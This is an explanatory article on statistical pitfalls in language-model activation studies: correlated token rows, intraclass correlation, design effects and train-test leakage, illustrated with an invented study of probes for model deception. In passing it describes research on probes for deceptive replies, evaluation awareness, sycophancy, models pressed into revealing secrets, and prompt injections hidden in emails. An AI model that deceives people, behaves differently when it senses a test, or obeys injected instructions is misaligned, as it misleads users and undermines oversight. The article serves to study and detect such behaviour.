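# Scenario-level and token-level statistics in studies of language model activations

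## How a few prompts become thousands of data points

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers record to learn whether the model internally represents, for instance, that a statement is false or that a conversation is a test. The model produces a new list for every word or word fragment it reads or writes, so a study that begins with a few dozen texts may end with a table of thousands of rows. Rows from the same text resemble each other, which affects the error bars researchers report and the scores of any classifiers they train on the rows. The same problem arises in older kinds of research, such as surveys that sample whole households and experiments that measure one animal many times.

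### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model can process a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes the two parts of a layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own, transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector for token i changes from one layer to the next like this:

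vector after the layer = vector before it + output of attention + output of the perceptron

An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token. Papers also call it the hidden state, or refer to the residual stream, which is the running sum that passes through the layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that the attention heads at a given token read the vectors of that token and the ones before it. The activation at the 200th token can therefore contain information from the 199 earlier tokens, which is one reason activations from the same text have so much in common.

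*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. In that model, a single text of 250 tokens produces 12,000 activations, or about 61 million numbers.

### How researchers build an activation study

Researchers write or collect texts that differ in the property they care about, run the model on them, and save the activations at chosen tokens and layers. They label each activation and look for a pattern that correlates with the label.

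In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, represents the difference between a test and real use. They assembled six sets of contrasting prompts and recorded activations at all 80 layers. For each set and layer, they subtracted the mean activation on one side of the contrast from the mean on the other. This gave them 480 vectors, each a direction from one kind of text towards the other. To score a new prompt, they multiplied each token's activation by the direction, number by number, added up the products, and averaged these sums over all tokens in the prompt.

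A direction used this way is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. Subtracting means is the simplest way to make one. Many studies instead use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception, trained such probes at layer 20 on activations averaged over each response, excluding its last five tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists other ways to get one score per text, including taking the highest score at any token or the score at the last token. Averaging before training leaves one row per response in the data table, while training on each token separately leaves hundreds.

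Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, explains it as the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues selected reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier based only on prompt length. They picked the best of the 80 layers by its AUROC on the same dataset, so 0.816 is probably somewhat inflated, though it is far above the baselines.

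### The running example

An invented study will serve as the example from here on. Researchers write 40 scenarios, each a separate situation. In 20 of them the model ends up deceiving someone, and in the other 20 it answers honestly. In scenario 1 the model plays an assistant at a car dealership and hides a gearbox fault from a buyer. In scenario 21 it works at a hotel reception and tells a guest that the pool is shut, which is true. The model writes one reply of 250 tokens in each scenario, and the researchers save the activation of every reply token at one layer. Each activation has 4,096 numbers. The data table has 40 × 250 = 10,000 rows:

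| Row | Scenario | Token position | Activation (4,096 numbers) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (car dealership) | 1 | 0.42, −1.10, 0.07, … | deceptive |
| 2 | 1 (car dealership) | 2 | 0.39, −0.95, 0.11, … | deceptive |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 250 | 1 (car dealership) | 250 | 0.51, −1.02, 0.02, … | deceptive |
| 251 | 2 (job reference) | 1 | −0.20, 0.33, 0.64, … | deceptive |
| … | … | … | … | … |
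| 5,001 | 21 (hotel reception) | 1 | 0.08, 0.71, −0.45, … | honest |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10,000 | 40 (bank branch) | 250 | −0.66, 0.12, 0.30, … | honest |

Every row in a scenario has the same label. All 250 rows of scenario 1 are labelled "deceptive", including the rows for commas and for the word "the". The researchers therefore made only 40 labelling decisions to produce the table's 10,000 labels. An AUROC over all rows compares each deceptive row with each honest row, which gives 25 million pairs of rows from only 400 pairs of scenarios.

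### Standard errors, p-values and cross-validation

Suppose the researchers compare the mean activations of the deceptive and honest rows along some direction. To judge how far chance could have moved the difference, they can use the standard error, which is the typical amount an estimate would vary if they repeated the whole study with fresh data. For the mean of n independent measurements with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n, so quadrupling n halves it. The common 95% error bar extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate.

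A p-value expresses the same uncertainty in the form of a probability. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data, such as a difference between two means, would be at least as extreme as the value observed. The statistical model normally includes an assumption about which measurements are independent, and the p-value is only as reliable as that assumption. One way to compute a p-value is to shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shuffled the labels of 100 prompts and reran its entire probing procedure 200 times for each layer, which showed how well the procedure scores when the labels are meaningless.

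In the same study, each activation had 8,192 numbers. With only 100 examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so it needs to be tested on data it did not see in training. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, explains that a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on those samples and fail on new ones. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into k parts, called folds, train on all but one, and test on the one they left out. They repeat this until every fold has served as the test set once, then average the scores.

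Researchers also have to decide whether to divide the rows at random or by scenario. In the running example, five folds could be five random sets of 2,000 rows, or five sets of eight complete scenarios, which also come to 2,000 rows each. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both methods. For one part of the data, the researchers held out one of eight types of scenario at a time, and for another part they used ten random folds. Holding out a type of scenario measures how well a probe does on a kind of situation absent from its training data, while random folds measure how well it does on new samples from the mix it was trained on.

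### Levels within levels

The formula s/√n requires a count of independent measurements, and an activation study offers several candidates. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests of language models as nested data: responses belong to items, items to tasks, and tasks to broader domains, with the whole structure repeated for each model. Activation data have a similar structure. From the outside in:

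| Level | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | everything collected for one study | 1 |
| Template | a fill-in pattern that yields several scenarios | none; each scenario written separately |
| Scenario | one independently written or sampled situation | 40 |
| Paraphrase | one wording of a scenario | 1 per scenario |
| Generation | one reply that the model samples | 1 per wording |
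| Token | one unit of a reply | 250 per generation |

Published datasets often have several entries at levels where the running example has only one. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, turned 60 original requests into 600 reworded ones and ran each ten times, for a total of 6,000 runs. One of Nadaf's measurements uses 5,200 generations from eight questions. Nadaf groups each question with its paraphrases and all the resulting generations into one cluster, a set of rows that may be correlated because they share a source.

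Different scenarios can share a template, which is easy to overlook. Raghav's six scenarios all use one template, in which a second AI agent presses the model over many rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token or a reserve price. For one model, the development data from these scenarios include 152 conversations under pressure and 2,976 scored calls to the model. The model revealed the secret in 66 of those calls. Raghav trained the probe on five scenarios and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each scenario had been the test. Every test call therefore came from a new scenario, but one with the same template as the training scenarios.

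Layers and attention heads are another grouping, and they cut across the levels in the table because every token has an activation at every layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) stored one activation per layer for each of 600 prompts in a 36-layer model, which produced 21,600 activations from only 600 prompts.

The same problem arises when a study uses attention heads as its data points. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared retrieval heads, which copy a fact from earlier in a long text, with all other heads on a property of their weights. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, the two groups differed by 0.47 standard deviations on average. Heads within a layer share their inputs, so Bayram tested the difference by shuffling the retrieval label 10,000 times, only among heads of the same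 layer. This keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer fixed, so a difference that arises only because those heads are in particular layers does not count as evidence. The p-value was 0.43 in LLaMA-2-7B, but 0.0001 in OLMo-2-7B, where the difference was almost equal at 0.50 standard deviations.

### A narrow error bar and an inflated score

Treating correlated rows as independent barely changes an estimate but makes its error bar too narrow. In the running example, suppose the researchers summarise each activation by its position along the deception direction, and these positions have a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If they count 5,000 independent rows per group, the standard error of the difference between the group means is √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02. In the extreme case where all 250 tokens of a scenario yield the same number, each group has only 20 separate measurements,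 and the standard error is √(1/20 + 1/20), about 0.32. A difference of 0.3 is therefore fifteen standard errors from zero if the researchers count rows, but less than one if they count scenarios. Real activations fall between full independence and exact repetition.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the word to studies that analyse a model's individual responses as if they came from independent participants. Nadaf remarks that the mistake is hard to catch by inspection, because the estimate stays the same while the interval narrows. The estimate can change when prompts have different numbers of rows, because prompts with more rows then count for more in a row-level average. Nadaf computed one contrast both ways and got −1,636,160 from rows and −1,593,247 from prompts, a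 gap of less than 3%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, judged that some published intervals were probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests, which ask several questions about each passage.

Dividing a scenario between training and test data can shift the estimate itself. If the researchers assign the 10,000 rows to five folds at random, then in each round about 200 rows of the car-dealership scenario land in the training data and about 50 in the test data. The probe can label those 50 correctly by detecting cars and gearboxes rather than deception, and its AUROC will then overstate how well it would do on a 41st scenario. This is called leakage, because information about the test labels reaches the probe through the training data. *Temporal Preference Concepts* splits its prompts by pair for this reason, since the two members of a pair share the text of a question.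 scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* keeps each group of rows within one fold.

Either error can occur without the other. Researchers who only compare two means have no train-test split, so nothing can leak, but they can still count 40 scenarios as 10,000 independent data points. Similarly, if a probe is tested on 2,000 rows from eight complete scenarios held out of training, its score is fair, but an error bar that treats those rows as independent is too narrow. Researchers can also split rows at random and then compute the uncertainty by scenario. The error bar then accounts for the correlation within scenarios but is centred on an inflated score.

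Correlated rows do not always inflate a score, even under a random split. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probed how a model responds to a disturbance in its written reasoning, using several continuations of each question. Keeping all continuations of a question in the same fold changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task. The paper takes this as confirmation that the probes detect behaviour rather than features of individual questions, which is a fair reading of the score. The result does not settle how wide the error bar should be, because continuations of one question may still succeed or fail together.

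## Why activations from the same text resemble each other

Every token in the car-dealership reply comes from the same conversation, about the same car, in the same salesman's voice. The activations at those tokens contain some of this shared information, so they resemble each other more than they resemble activations from the hotel or bank scenarios. The way a language model computes activations adds to the resemblance. Researchers also add to it when they give a whole scenario one label, sample several replies to one prompt, or fill in a template.

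### Topic, style and speaker

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of variable that determine what a speaker says next. High-level variables, such as the meaning of the passage and the speaker's intent and style, stay about the same from token to token, while low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, are specific to a single token. If activations encode both kinds, every activation in a sentence about photosynthesis contains something like "plant biology", but only those at words like "plants" contain "plural noun".

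They assume that the high-level variables are constant over a text, which can't be exactly right for a text that changes subject. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in 50 short stories with clear breaks between events. They trained a network to split each activation of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, into a part it could predict from the earlier tokens and a new part. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens belonged to the same event. In the dealership reply, two tokens about the price probably have more in common than a token about the price and one about the test drive, although the setting is the same throughout.

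### Attention to the same earlier tokens

Attention would make the activations in a text similar even if the text had no topic. The model draws on the same first 150 tokens at token 150 and at token 200 of a reply. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, isolated this effect in a small untrained model with random weights. Attention in such a model spreads almost evenly over the preceding text, so each layer adds an average of that text to every activation, and the averages for two tokens overlap. The resulting correlation was about the same at every distance between tokens and grew from 0.013 after the first layer to 0.066 after the fourth.

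Training removed most of this uniform correlation. Attention in a trained model is selective, so what the activations share depends on which information the model carries forward. They can share a great deal. When Lubana and colleagues approximated activations from two trained models as weighted sums of earlier activations, 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. With 500 freely chosen weights, even unrelated vectors would account for some of the variance, so this result doesn't mean that any two tokens have a correlation of 0.8.

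### Labels, repeated replies and templates

In the running example, the label varies only between scenarios, as do the setting, the speaker and everything else that stays fixed within a text. If a scenario contained both deceptive and honest tokens, the researchers could subtract one group's activations from the other's to cancel whatever the two groups had in common. They can't do this when each scenario has only one label. Collecting more tokens from the dealership scenario doesn't help, because those tokens are also about cars.

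In some datasets, the label changes partway through a text. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) joined segments from different exam subjects into one sequence and trained probes to identify the current subject. Researchers studying deception can rarely do this, because a reply that conceals a fault is usually deceptive as a whole.

Activations from several replies to one prompt have even more in common. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so ten replies to the same prompt have identical activations at every prompt token, apart from rounding. If two replies open with the same five words, their activations match at those words too. The activations diverge once the sampled words differ, but the replies still share a subject, such as the same buyer and the same gearbox.

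Separate scenarios resemble each other when they share a template. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examined probes on 40 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark in which each dataset covers one grammatical phenomenon. Sentences written for the same phenomenon tend to look alike, and the probes' accuracy across pairs of datasets correlated with how similar the sentences were in length, vocabulary and the model's representations. Some of what looks like knowledge of a grammatical rule may therefore be surface similarity. If the researchers in the running example had filled each of four templates with ten products and names, scenarios from the same template would be correlated in the same way, which would be a case for treating the template as the cluster.

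### Correlation at a distance

Cagnetta and Acevedo made the most direct measurement of how activations in a text resemble each other. They standardise the activations by subtracting, at each position, the average over many texts, and then rescaling so that the mean squared length is 1. If φ_t is the standardised activation at position t and T is a reference position near the end of the text, the autocorrelation at a distance of τ tokens is

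c(τ) = average over texts of φ_(T−τ) · φ_T

The dot is the multiply-and-add operation that also turns an activation into a probe score. The result is 1 at distance 0 and averages 0 for unrelated activations. Before the first layer, c(τ) roughly measures how much more often than chance the same token occurs at both positions.

They first applied it to an artificial language in which they knew everything that tokens have in common. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair, further rules replace each symbol in the pair with another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. A hidden symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them, a symbol two levels up governs four, and so on. The two researchers trained a five-layer model on this language until its predictions were nearly as good as the rules allow.

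If the model keeps a hidden symbol in its activations only while that symbol is relevant, the autocorrelation should fall in steps, at the distances where the hidden symbols stop applying. In layer 4 it fell by a factor of 7 between distances 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between distances 7 and 8, where the theory predicts two of the steps. Symbols that the model kept in its activations accounted for 55 to 95% of the autocorrelation up to the second drop. The steps also appeared one after another during training, as the model learned each level of the grammar. The last layer, by contrast, mostly encoded upcoming tokens and had lost most of the long-lasting symbols. These results come from one grammar and one training run, but the prediction was specific enough that the match is good evidence for the mechanism.

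### Persistent features in five open models

Nobody has a list of the hidden variables behind ordinary English, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders as a substitute. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list of thousands. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of word. A feature's persistence is the number of consecutive tokens at which it is active.

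They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M on two collections of English text, The Pile and WikiText. In all five models, the autocorrelation at a given distance was larger in deeper layers, though the order of the layers was less regular in Pythia. It fell to about zero within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but levelled off in the deepest and stayed above zero across the whole text. They limited extreme activation values before measuring the autocorrelation, but the curves for Gemma 2 9B looked the same without this step.

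Features also lasted longer in deeper layers. Across the layers of each model, median persistence correlated with autocorrelation summed over all distances, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.93 depending on the model and the text. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers, and neighbouring layers are not independent data points.

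Removing features is a better test. They took the 500 longest stretches over which a persistent feature stayed active, removed the feature's direction from every token in the stretch except the last, and measured how far the autocorrelation with the last token fell. The table gives the reduction in per cent, for The Pile first and WikiText second:

| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | One non-persistent feature |
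|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 / 3.2 | 7.5 / 5.8 | 58.8 / 68.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2 / 3.0 | 6.2 / 4.6 | 53.0 / 53.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2 / 13.3 | 18.0 / 24.3 | 43.7 / 60.4 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4 / 4.2 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 68.1 / 64.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 / 7.3 | 20.3 / 10.3 | 65.8 / 67.6 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

One direction among thousands accounts for 3 to 13% of the autocorrelation, which is a lot, although the experiment deliberately picked the most persistent cases. The comparison with non-persistent features is not entirely fair, because persistent features also tend to make up more of the activation. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, their median share of its squared length was 1.2%, against 0.29% for non-persistent features. This fourfold difference in size probably doesn't explain the whole result, because removing a persistent feature reduced the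 autocorrelation by 3.0%, while removing a non-persistent one reduced it by practically nothing. Removing every active feature still left about a third to a half of the autocorrelation, partly because sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly.

### An offset, a slow part and noise

The flat tail in the deepest layers could mean that similarity fades extremely slowly, or that all the tokens of a text share a component that doesn't fade. Cagnetta and Acevedo distinguished between these explanations by shuffling the tokens' activations within each text. Shuffling destroys any pattern that depends on distance and leaves the text's average activation unchanged.

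Call that average m, and let δ_t = φ_t − m be the deviation of token t from it. The deviations within a text add up to zero, so for a text of T tokens

average of φ_s · φ_t over all pairs of different tokens = ‖m‖² − (average of ‖δ_t‖²) / (T − 1)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The second term was below 0.01 in their data. After shuffling, then, the autocorrelation should be the same at every distance and about equal to the squared length of the text's average activation. That is what they found in Gemma 2 2B, and the level rose with depth. When they left the tokens in order and subtracted m instead, the flat tail disappeared. The remaining autocorrelation faded with distance, and its total grew only through about the first half of the network.

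The same control showed that features don't last longer in deep layers merely because they are active more often. With tokens in their real order, the mean persistence of the most active features rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the model. When the tokens were shuffled within each text, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Even in deep layers, most features are active only briefly, while a few last for tens of tokens.

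The part that fades can be divided further. Lubana and colleagues split the variation of activations over a text into a slow half and a fast half. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the part they could predict from earlier tokens scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, and for the new part the scores were almost exactly reversed. Together, the two studies suggest a simple model of an activation:

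activation = scenario offset + slowly varying part + token noise

The scenario offset, which includes the dealership setting, is the same for all tokens of a scenario and differs between scenarios. The slowly varying part covers things that last for a sentence or an event, such as the discussion of the price. Token noise is everything specific to one token. It is noise only for a study of deception, and may contain information that the model uses.

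For a single number taken from each activation, such as a probe score, the model gives a simple formula. Let A, B and E be the shares of the variance due to the offset, the slow part and the noise, with A + B + E = 1, and suppose that the correlation of the slow part shrinks by a factor r with each token. Two tokens of one scenario that are τ tokens apart then have the correlation

A + B × r^τ

With A = 0.2, B = 0.3, E = 0.5 and r = 0.9, this is 0.47 for neighbouring tokens, 0.30 at a distance of 10 and 0.20 at a distance of 100. Averaging over the 250 tokens of a reply reduces the variance from the noise to only 0.002 and the variance from the slow part to about 0.02. The offset still contributes the full 0.2, because it is identical in every token. It is therefore the most damaging of the three in a study that counts tokens, even though it has the smallest share of the variance in this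 example.

The formula is an approximation. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that correlations in texts with a hierarchical structure tend to fade more slowly than a constant factor r implies, and Lubana and colleagues found that the autocorrelation depends on the position in the text as well as on the distance. The first token's activation can be ten to a hundred times larger in norm than the others, so it is often best to leave it out. Whether something counts as part of the offset or the slow part also depends on the length of the texts. For example, a subject that lasts for 1,000 tokens is effectively an offset in a reply of 250 tokens.

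### A probe score can be more or less correlated than the whole activation

The autocorrelation c(τ) describes all 4,096 numbers of an activation at once, whereas studies of deception usually use one direction. The dot product adds up contributions from every direction, so c(τ) is an average of the correlations along the separate directions, weighted by each direction's share of the total variance. Suppose the deception direction holds 1% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.8 at a distance of 50 tokens, while the rest of the activation averages 0.1. The whole vector then has a correlation of 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11, and a researcher who used that figure for the probe score would greatly underestimate how correlated the probe scores are. The figure for the whole vector can also be too high, because a direction that mostly registers punctuation may be nearly uncorrelated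 across tokens in a layer where the whole vector is strongly correlated.

Luo and colleagues found that ordinary sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B decay at widely different rates. They measured how far activations still pointed in a feature's direction some tokens after the feature had been active, as a share of the initial rise above the feature's average. A share of 1 means the whole rise remains, and 0 means it has gone. Decay was slower in natural documents than in control texts pieced together from sentences of different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the continuity of the whole document. They also point out that two texts can have the same overall correlation because of entirely different features.

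They then built an autoencoder that learns a separate rate of decay for each feature, and used it to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They trained probes at the last token of the untrusted material and tested them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on the fastest half of the features did well at first but then fell towards chance, while probes on the slowest 1% kept a clearer signal. Some of this persistence comes from the autoencoder's design, which carries each feature's earlier values forward, but a probe that still detects an email hundreds of tokens later will give similar scores to all the tokens in between.

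A probe's score at one token can evidently predict a good deal about its scores over the next few hundred tokens. *Don't Ask* (2026) used four probes, each for a different concept, in several models, and compared the score at a single header token, just before a response, with the average score over the response. In 23 of 32 combinations of model and concept, the header score correlated more strongly with the same probe's average than with any other probe's. If header scores were unrelated to later scores, this would happen in about 8.

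Even the layer with the strongest correlation depends on what researchers measure. For whole activations, it is usually one of the deepest layers. When each text's average is subtracted, the correlation levels off around the middle of the network. Cagnetta and Acevedo also cite work by Gurnee and colleagues in which the dominant concept in each activation was most persistent in the intermediate layers. Published curves are therefore a poor guide to how correlated the rows of a new study will be. In the running example, the researchers would have to compute the probe score for all 10,000 rows, then use the intraclass correlation to measure how similar the 250 scores within each scenario are.

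## How correlation reduces the effective sample size

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from differences between clusters. If the probe scores in the running example have an ICC of 0.1, a tenth of their variance comes from differences between scenarios and the rest from differences between tokens of the same scenario. The ICC also equals the correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen tokens from the same scenario. The ICC and the number of tokens per scenario determine how many independent measurements the 10,000 rows are equivalent to.

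### The variance of a mean

Suppose there are J scenarios of m tokens each, and split every probe score into three parts:

score = overall mean + scenario offset + token deviation

If σ² is the total variance of the scores, the offset has variance ρσ² and the token deviation has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Assume for now that the token deviations are independent of each other. Averaging over the m tokens of a scenario divides the variance of the deviations by m but leaves the offset unchanged. The mean of one scenario therefore has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m, and averaging over J independent scenarios divides this by J:

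variance of the mean = (σ²/J) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

A researcher who treats all Jm rows as independent would use σ²/(Jm) instead. The ratio of the true variance to this naive one is the design effect:

design effect = m × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of rows, Jm, divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. It equals the number of rows when ρ = 0 and the number of scenarios when ρ = 1. As m grows, it approaches J/ρ but never exceeds it, because adding tokens to each scenario averages out only the token deviations and leaves the number of scenario offsets at J.

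The upper limit on the effective sample size can be very low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times each. On one benchmark the ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At an ICC of 0.50, no number of ratings of an item would be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

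### False positives in the running example

With 40 scenarios of 250 tokens each and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9, so the 10,000 rows are equivalent to about 386 independent ones. Adding more tokens per scenario cannot raise this number above 40/0.1 = 400. The first 50 tokens of each scenario already give an effective sample size of 339, and the other 200 add only 47. Extending every reply to 1,000 tokens would add another 10, while writing 40 more scenarios of 250 tokens would add 386.

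The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √25.9, or about 5.1. Suppose the researchers compare the average scores of the deceptive and honest scenarios, and there is no true difference. A test at the 5% level rejects this null hypothesis when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With the naive standard error, it rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96/√25.9 = 0.385 true standard errors, which happens 70% of the time under a normal distribution.

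| ICC | Design effect | Effective rows out of 10,000 | Naive standard error too small by a factor of | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 8,006 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 2,865 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 25.9 | 386 | 5.1 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 75.7 | 132 | 8.7 | 82% |
| 1 | 250 | 40 | 15.8 | 90% |

These figures are calculated from a statistical model that assumes normally distributed scenario means, replies of equal length and the same ICC in both groups. An ICC of 0.01 would be barely visible in a plot of the scores, but it raises the false-positive rate to 29% because each scenario has so many tokens.

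Several studies have reported ICCs for the answers of language models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which examined sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The ICC by prompt was 0.171, which reduces the effective sample size to about 1,716 and means the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were large enough to remain significant despite this correlation. A test that compared three generations of models prompt by prompt gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³.

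The conclusions of *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, depend more on the correction. The benchmark derives about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, and the ICC within rules averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. For a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the three leading models are no longer distinguishable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, is an extreme case. It runs each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times, at a setting that makes the replies almost deterministic. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about √30, or 5.5, times too small.

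These ICCs suggest that 0.1 is not a pessimistic assumption, but none of them describes a probe score, so they can't replace an estimate from the activations.

### Estimating the ICC

To estimate the ICC, the researchers compute two quantities from the probe scores. One is the variance of the scenario means, and the other is the average variance of the tokens within a scenario. The scenario means also contain a little token noise, which has to come off:

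between-scenario variance = variance of scenario means − (within-scenario variance)/m

ICC = between-scenario variance / (between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance)

For example, if the scenario means have a variance of 0.1036 and the tokens within a scenario have an average variance of 0.9, the correction is 0.9/250 = 0.0036. This leaves a between-scenario variance of 0.1 and an ICC of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1.

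The researchers should compute the variance of the scenario means separately for the deceptive and the honest scenarios, then average the two. If they pool all 40 scenarios, any true difference between deception and honesty counts as variance between scenarios, so a larger effect leads to a larger correction. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, reports both calculations for one comparison between query languages. The design effect was 3.83 when computed within each language and 5.35 when pooled.

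The estimate is also imprecise in a study of this size. With 40 scenarios and normally distributed scores, an estimated ICC of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.16, which corresponds to design effects from 18 to 40. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) recommends at least 30 clusters for an accurate estimate of how much clusters vary. The running example meets this recommendation, though many activation studies would not.

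### Fading correlation and unequal lengths

The formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ assumes that any two tokens of a scenario are equally correlated. Neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than distant ones, so let ρ(τ) be the correlation at a distance of τ tokens. The design effect then becomes

design effect = 1 + 2 × sum over τ from 1 to m − 1 of (1 − τ/m) × ρ(τ)

The factor (1 − τ/m) appears because a reply contains fewer pairs of tokens that are far apart. If ρ is constant, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

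In the model of an offset, a slow part and noise, ρ(τ) was 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9^τ. For 250 tokens, the design effect is 1 + 49.8 + 5.2 = 56, where 49.8 comes from the offset and 5.2 from the slow part, so the effective sample size is about 179 rows. Without the offset, the design effect would be about 6 and would level off at 6.4 as the replies got longer. The effective sample size would then grow without limit, by roughly one row for every six tokens.

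The design effect may never level off if the correlation falls in proportion to some power of the distance (a power law). Cagnetta and Acevedo describe this pattern as typical of hierarchical texts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports a power law for correlations between tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and a two-stage power law in WikiText. A probe score may behave differently. If its correlation were 0.3/√τ, the design effect would be 12.8 for replies of 250 tokens and 25.4 for replies of 1,000, so four times as many tokens would only double the effective sample size.

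When the scenarios are equally long, the researchers can still use 1 + (m − 1)ρ without knowing the shape of the curve. The design effect depends on the average correlation over all pairs of tokens in a scenario, and the estimate from scenario means and within-scenario variance measures this average.

Unequal lengths require a different value of m. If the researchers average over all rows, long scenarios have more influence, and the right value is the size-weighted mean length:

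m̃ = (sum of squared lengths) / (sum of lengths)

Suppose 20 replies have 50 tokens and 20 have 450, and half the replies of each length are deceptive. The total is still 10,000 rows and the mean length 250, but the size-weighted mean m̃ is 410. At an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 41.9 instead of 25.9, and the effective sample size falls from 386 to 239. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) found in simulations that using the plain mean cluster size understated the standard deviation of estimated cutoffs by 29% when cluster sizes ranged from 1 to 16.

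### Scenarios that contain both labels

The scenario offset cancels when researchers compare deceptive and honest tokens within a scenario. Suppose each of the 40 replies contains 125 deceptive and 125 honest tokens, perhaps because the salesman lies about the gearbox and tells the truth about the price. Within each reply, the researchers subtract the mean activation on honest tokens from the mean activation on deceptive tokens, then average the 40 differences.

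Let ω² be the variance of the true effect between scenarios. The average difference then has these variances:

true variance = (1/J) × [ω² + 4(1 − ρ)σ²/m]

naive variance = 4σ²/(Jm)

If deception shifts the score by the same amount in every scenario, ω² is zero and the true variance is 1 − ρ times the naive one. The naive standard error is then too large, by 5% at an ICC of 0.1 and by 41% at an ICC of 0.5. Applying the design effect of 25.9 would make the standard error more than five times its correct size. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its comparisons between models, which all answered the same prompts, and it applies the design effect when comparing prompts but not when comparing models within a prompt.

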